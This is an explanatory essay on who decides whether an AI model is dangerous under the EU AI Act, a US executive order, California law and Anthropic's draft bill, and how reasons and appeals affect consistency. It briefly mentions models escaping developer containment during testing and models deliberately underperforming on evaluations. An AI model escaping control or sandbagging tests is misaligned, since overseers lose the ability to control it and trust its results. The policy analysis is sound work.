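An expert panel can produce an estimate, but somebody with legal authority has to act on it. Some laws specify who decides and what steps they must follow, but leave the rest to their judgment. The consistency of these decisions depends on who makes them, what criteria they apply, whether they must give reasons, and whether anyone can appeal.

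### Designation in the European Union

The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above the threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, lists the criteria the Commission must consider. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The Commission must also consider the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it.

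The annex does not weight these criteria. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for "an overall assessment", and the Commission advises in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a small model on a larger one's outputs, and the result is a capable hacking agent with 200 business customers. After considering every criterion, one official might designate it because of its autonomy, while another might decline because its compute, size and reach are modest. Most of the criteria measure size or reach, so an official who counted how many were met would tend to clear a dangerous model with few users.

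*Article 52* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A company that disagrees can request a reassessment after six months if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and can try again six months after a refusal. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a company might cite its competitors' progress as a new reason. If the Commission agreed, the company would no longer have extra duties for the model, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

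The EU treaties also require the Commission to give reasons for its decisions and allow companies to challenge them in court. In complex technical cases, EU judges usually look for a manifest error and do not repeat the assessment. They would probably catch an official who ignored a criterion, but not one who gave a model's autonomy more weight than a colleague would. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require the list to include the Commission's reasons.

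### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Their main formal power is the "qualified alert". The European Commission's text of *Article 90* and the panel's own rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), set out the steps:

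1. The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk.
2. A majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, votes to issue an alert.
3. The panel sends the facts and its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for such models.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks begin only once it has an answer.
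5. The AI Office either closes the alert or informs a board of national representatives and uses its powers, such as demanding documents or testing the model.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard, which suits experts who have noticed something they cannot yet prove, though they must put their reasons in writing. Winning the vote may be harder, because the members' expertise ranges from hacking to compute measurement. Perhaps only ten would understand a particular biological danger, and they would have to persuade 21 others.

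Most panel members might not be allowed to see the main evidence. The panel can ask for a company's documents if a third of its members support the request, but only the member leading the task and two contributors may read them. The other 57 would then vote largely on what those three told them. Unlike the Glasgow physicists who visited Moscow, they would have had no chance to watch the work themselves.

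The AI Office must explain why it refuses to request documents for the panel, but the regulation does not require it to explain why it has closed an alert. Without that second explanation, the panel would find it hard to learn which suspicions are worth reporting.

By early December 2026 the European Commission had apparently designated no models under Annex XIII, and the panel had apparently issued no alerts. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, mentions no designations or alerts and describes a panel still working out the scope of its first projects. Little time had passed since the Commission's powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers took effect on 2 August (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August,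 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The compute threshold also covers many of the most capable models automatically, which leaves fewer for the Commission to designate.

So far the panel has acted as an adviser. The European Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

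Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Courts could settle this without judging how dangerous a model is, and their ruling would be a useful precedent because it would apply to later escapes of any model. Judging the companies' answers will take more expertise. An open letter that Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urges the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves.

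### A classified American benchmark

In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives a similar judgment to an intelligence official. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes this determination after consulting other officials.

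That phrase could mean that the director only sets the threshold, but Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean that the director also decides whether each model crosses it. Different officials comparing scores with a set threshold should nearly always agree, but if the director also rules on each model, the result could change with the director. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the term.

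The order attaches no duties to the label. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days (90 in an earlier version) before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly provides no authority for mandatory licensing and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to identify the risks.

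CBS News reported that officials finished the framework in August but did not release it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, had already objected that developers could not see or contest the benchmark. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its score.

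Hickok objects more broadly that smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot know what the threshold is, how officials set it, or how consistently they apply it. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. Drug approval and car safety, by contrast, involve published criteria and records that courts and independent experts can eventually review. A court that could not see the NSA's threshold could not check whether the agency had applied it correctly.

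There is a good security argument for some of this secrecy. Hickok acknowledges that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect, and secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data. But these reasons apply less to the procedure than to the tasks. Without revealing any exploits, the government could publish who decides, how many times testers run each model, how many models they have assessed, and how often a second team reaches the same result.

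It is harder to decide whether the cut-off should be secret. A foreign intelligence service that had not seen the tasks would gain little from knowing that the cut-off is 50 tasks out of 100, but a developer might use that number to keep its model's score just below it. The government could let judges with security clearance examine the cut-off in private. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, already rules on secret surveillance applications. That court usually hears only from the government, so if judges reviewed the cut-off in the same way, a developer would need a lawyer with security clearance to argue its side.

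### Interventions without a published procedure

The government also intervened outside the voluntary framework. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic in the second week of June, in a letter that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Later that month, Semafor reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users.

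It is unclear who judged Anthropic's models too dangerous. Lutnick signed the letter, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Axios describes the policy as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, so Anthropic's practical remedy was to negotiate.

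The officials may still have been right to require the model's suspension. The Congressional Research Service describes the model as having advanced cyber capabilities, and no regulation covered that danger. Writing one could have taken a year or more, while a letter takes days. Discretion is useful in emergencies because officials can act on facts the rules leave out, just as a colleague who knows about the professor's broken leg should overrule the formula.

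But Anthropic faced a legal restriction, while OpenAI received a request. Anthropic's models may have been more dangerous, or OpenAI may have been more willing to cooperate. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the administration over military use of its models, which may have influenced officials. No published procedure required them to explain the difference, so officials have no precedent to follow in the next case, and the next company cannot predict how it will be treated.

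The order's disclaimer about licensing only stops officials from using one section of the order as authority for a licensing requirement. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls under a different power, so the disclaimer did not prevent them. Axios concludes that the controls effectively created a licensing regime.

### Auditors and judges

California's SB 53 leaves more of the judgment to companies but adds outside checks. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

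Each company writes its own framework, so the law can hold a company to its promises but cannot make competitors promise the same things. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law. Detailed commitments make a breach easier to prove, but they also give companies a reason to promise less unless the state sets a minimum.

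In 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), they establish a state-recognised auditing framework with independent verification organisations, and Connecticut and Virginia already have such laws. Auditors could give officials a second opinion based on technical skills the state lacks. The value of that opinion depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor.

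An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' reports can depend on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

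California could copy the random assignment and central payment fairly easily, but the rechecks would be harder. Someone can return to a chimney and measure it again, and a second auditor can rerun a benchmark, but there is no measurement to check an auditor's overall conclusion that a model is safe.

Anthropic has proposed giving courts a larger role. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that provision because the wording was "not precise enough". Safety advocates called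 the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The requirement would prevent a repeat of June, when officials acted first and the company had to negotiate afterwards. A judge would hear both sides and give reasons. But the word "imminent" doesn't fit some dangers well. If specialists thought a model had a 5% chance of enabling a catastrophe within a year, many would want to stop its release, but a judge might reasonably find that the danger wasn't imminent.

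| Design | Who judges | Criteria | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation | The Commission | Annex XIII, without weights | Required by the EU treaties | Reassessment after six months, or the EU courts |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director | A classified benchmark | Assessments shared "as appropriate" | No enforceable right under the order |
| June 2026 interventions | Cabinet and White House officials | No clear published rules | Left to the officials | Mainly negotiation |
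| SB 53 | The developer, then the attorney general and courts | The developer's own framework | Required for material changes | The state courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court | Imminent catastrophic risk | The court's judgment | Presumably a higher court |

The burden of proof may matter more than any of these features. An EU developer above the compute threshold has to show that its model does not pose systemic risk, or accept the extra duties. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to show that the model is about to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed Anthropic's July models and rated the risk low, but did not confidently rule out misalignment. On that evidence, a law requiring proof of safety would have stopped the models, while one requiring proof of imminent catastrophe would have allowed them. When the evidence is this uncertain, a clear burden of proof makes officials'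 decisions more consistent, because most cases go against the side that has to prove its claim.

### What reasons and appeals can do for consistency

Written reasons help the next official compare cases. If the Commission designates a small model because it can work autonomously for days, and a year later declines to designate a similar model, it will have to explain the difference. A series of such decisions can gradually make a vague list of criteria more definite, and would supply the kind of examples that people using the AI Act questionnaire wanted. An appeal court can also choose between two readings of the same words, as with the NSA director's role, and bind every official to its choice.

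Requiring officials to apply a legal standard, give reasons and face appeals may not be enough to make their decisions consistent. American immigration judges work under all three requirements, but *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. Each judge's decisions may have looked reasonable on their own. The inconsistency was visible only because researchers could compare large numbers of similar cases.

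An AI regulator would have too few cases to tell whether its officials apply different standards by comparing how often they restrict models. Suppose one official tends to restrict 20% of models and another 40%, and each decides ten cases. About 22% of the time, the more lenient official would restrict at least as many models as the stricter one by chance. Even a clear difference might mean only that one official had received more dangerous models.

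Appeals also correct errors unevenly. A company has good reason to challenge a restriction, but normally nobody appeals when an official wrongly clears a dangerous model. Courts would therefore mostly hear claims that decisions were too strict, and their rulings could gradually narrow the grounds for restricting models. A legislature could counter this by letting a public body, such as the EU's scientific panel, challenge clearances too.

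Court review is also slow. A case in the EU's General Court often takes more than a year. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, and hardly anyone may still use the model by the time the court rules on it. A finding that a model was safe because it could not complete a 32-step attack does not show that its successor is safe. Rulings about method should remain useful for longer. A court might hold, for example, that testers must give a model the tools a real attacker would have, or that an official may not clear a model when there is unexplained evidence that it deliberately did badly on a test.

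Written reasons also may not show how an official reached a decision. In the example of the small hacking agent, a competent lawyer could write a convincing decision either way from the same file. Officials who expect a court to read their reasons may also prefer the grounds that are easiest to defend. A benchmark score is easier to defend than an evaluator's sense that a model was holding back, so the duty to give reasons could lead officials to disregard tacit knowledge even where the law lets them use it.

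Regulators can build up precedents before disputes arise. The EU's scientific panel has enough members to form two groups, which could separately judge the same files on older models and publish their reasons. Cases where the groups agreed would give officials worked examples to follow. The reasons published in the other cases would help identify which Annex XIII criteria need weights or a clearer definition.
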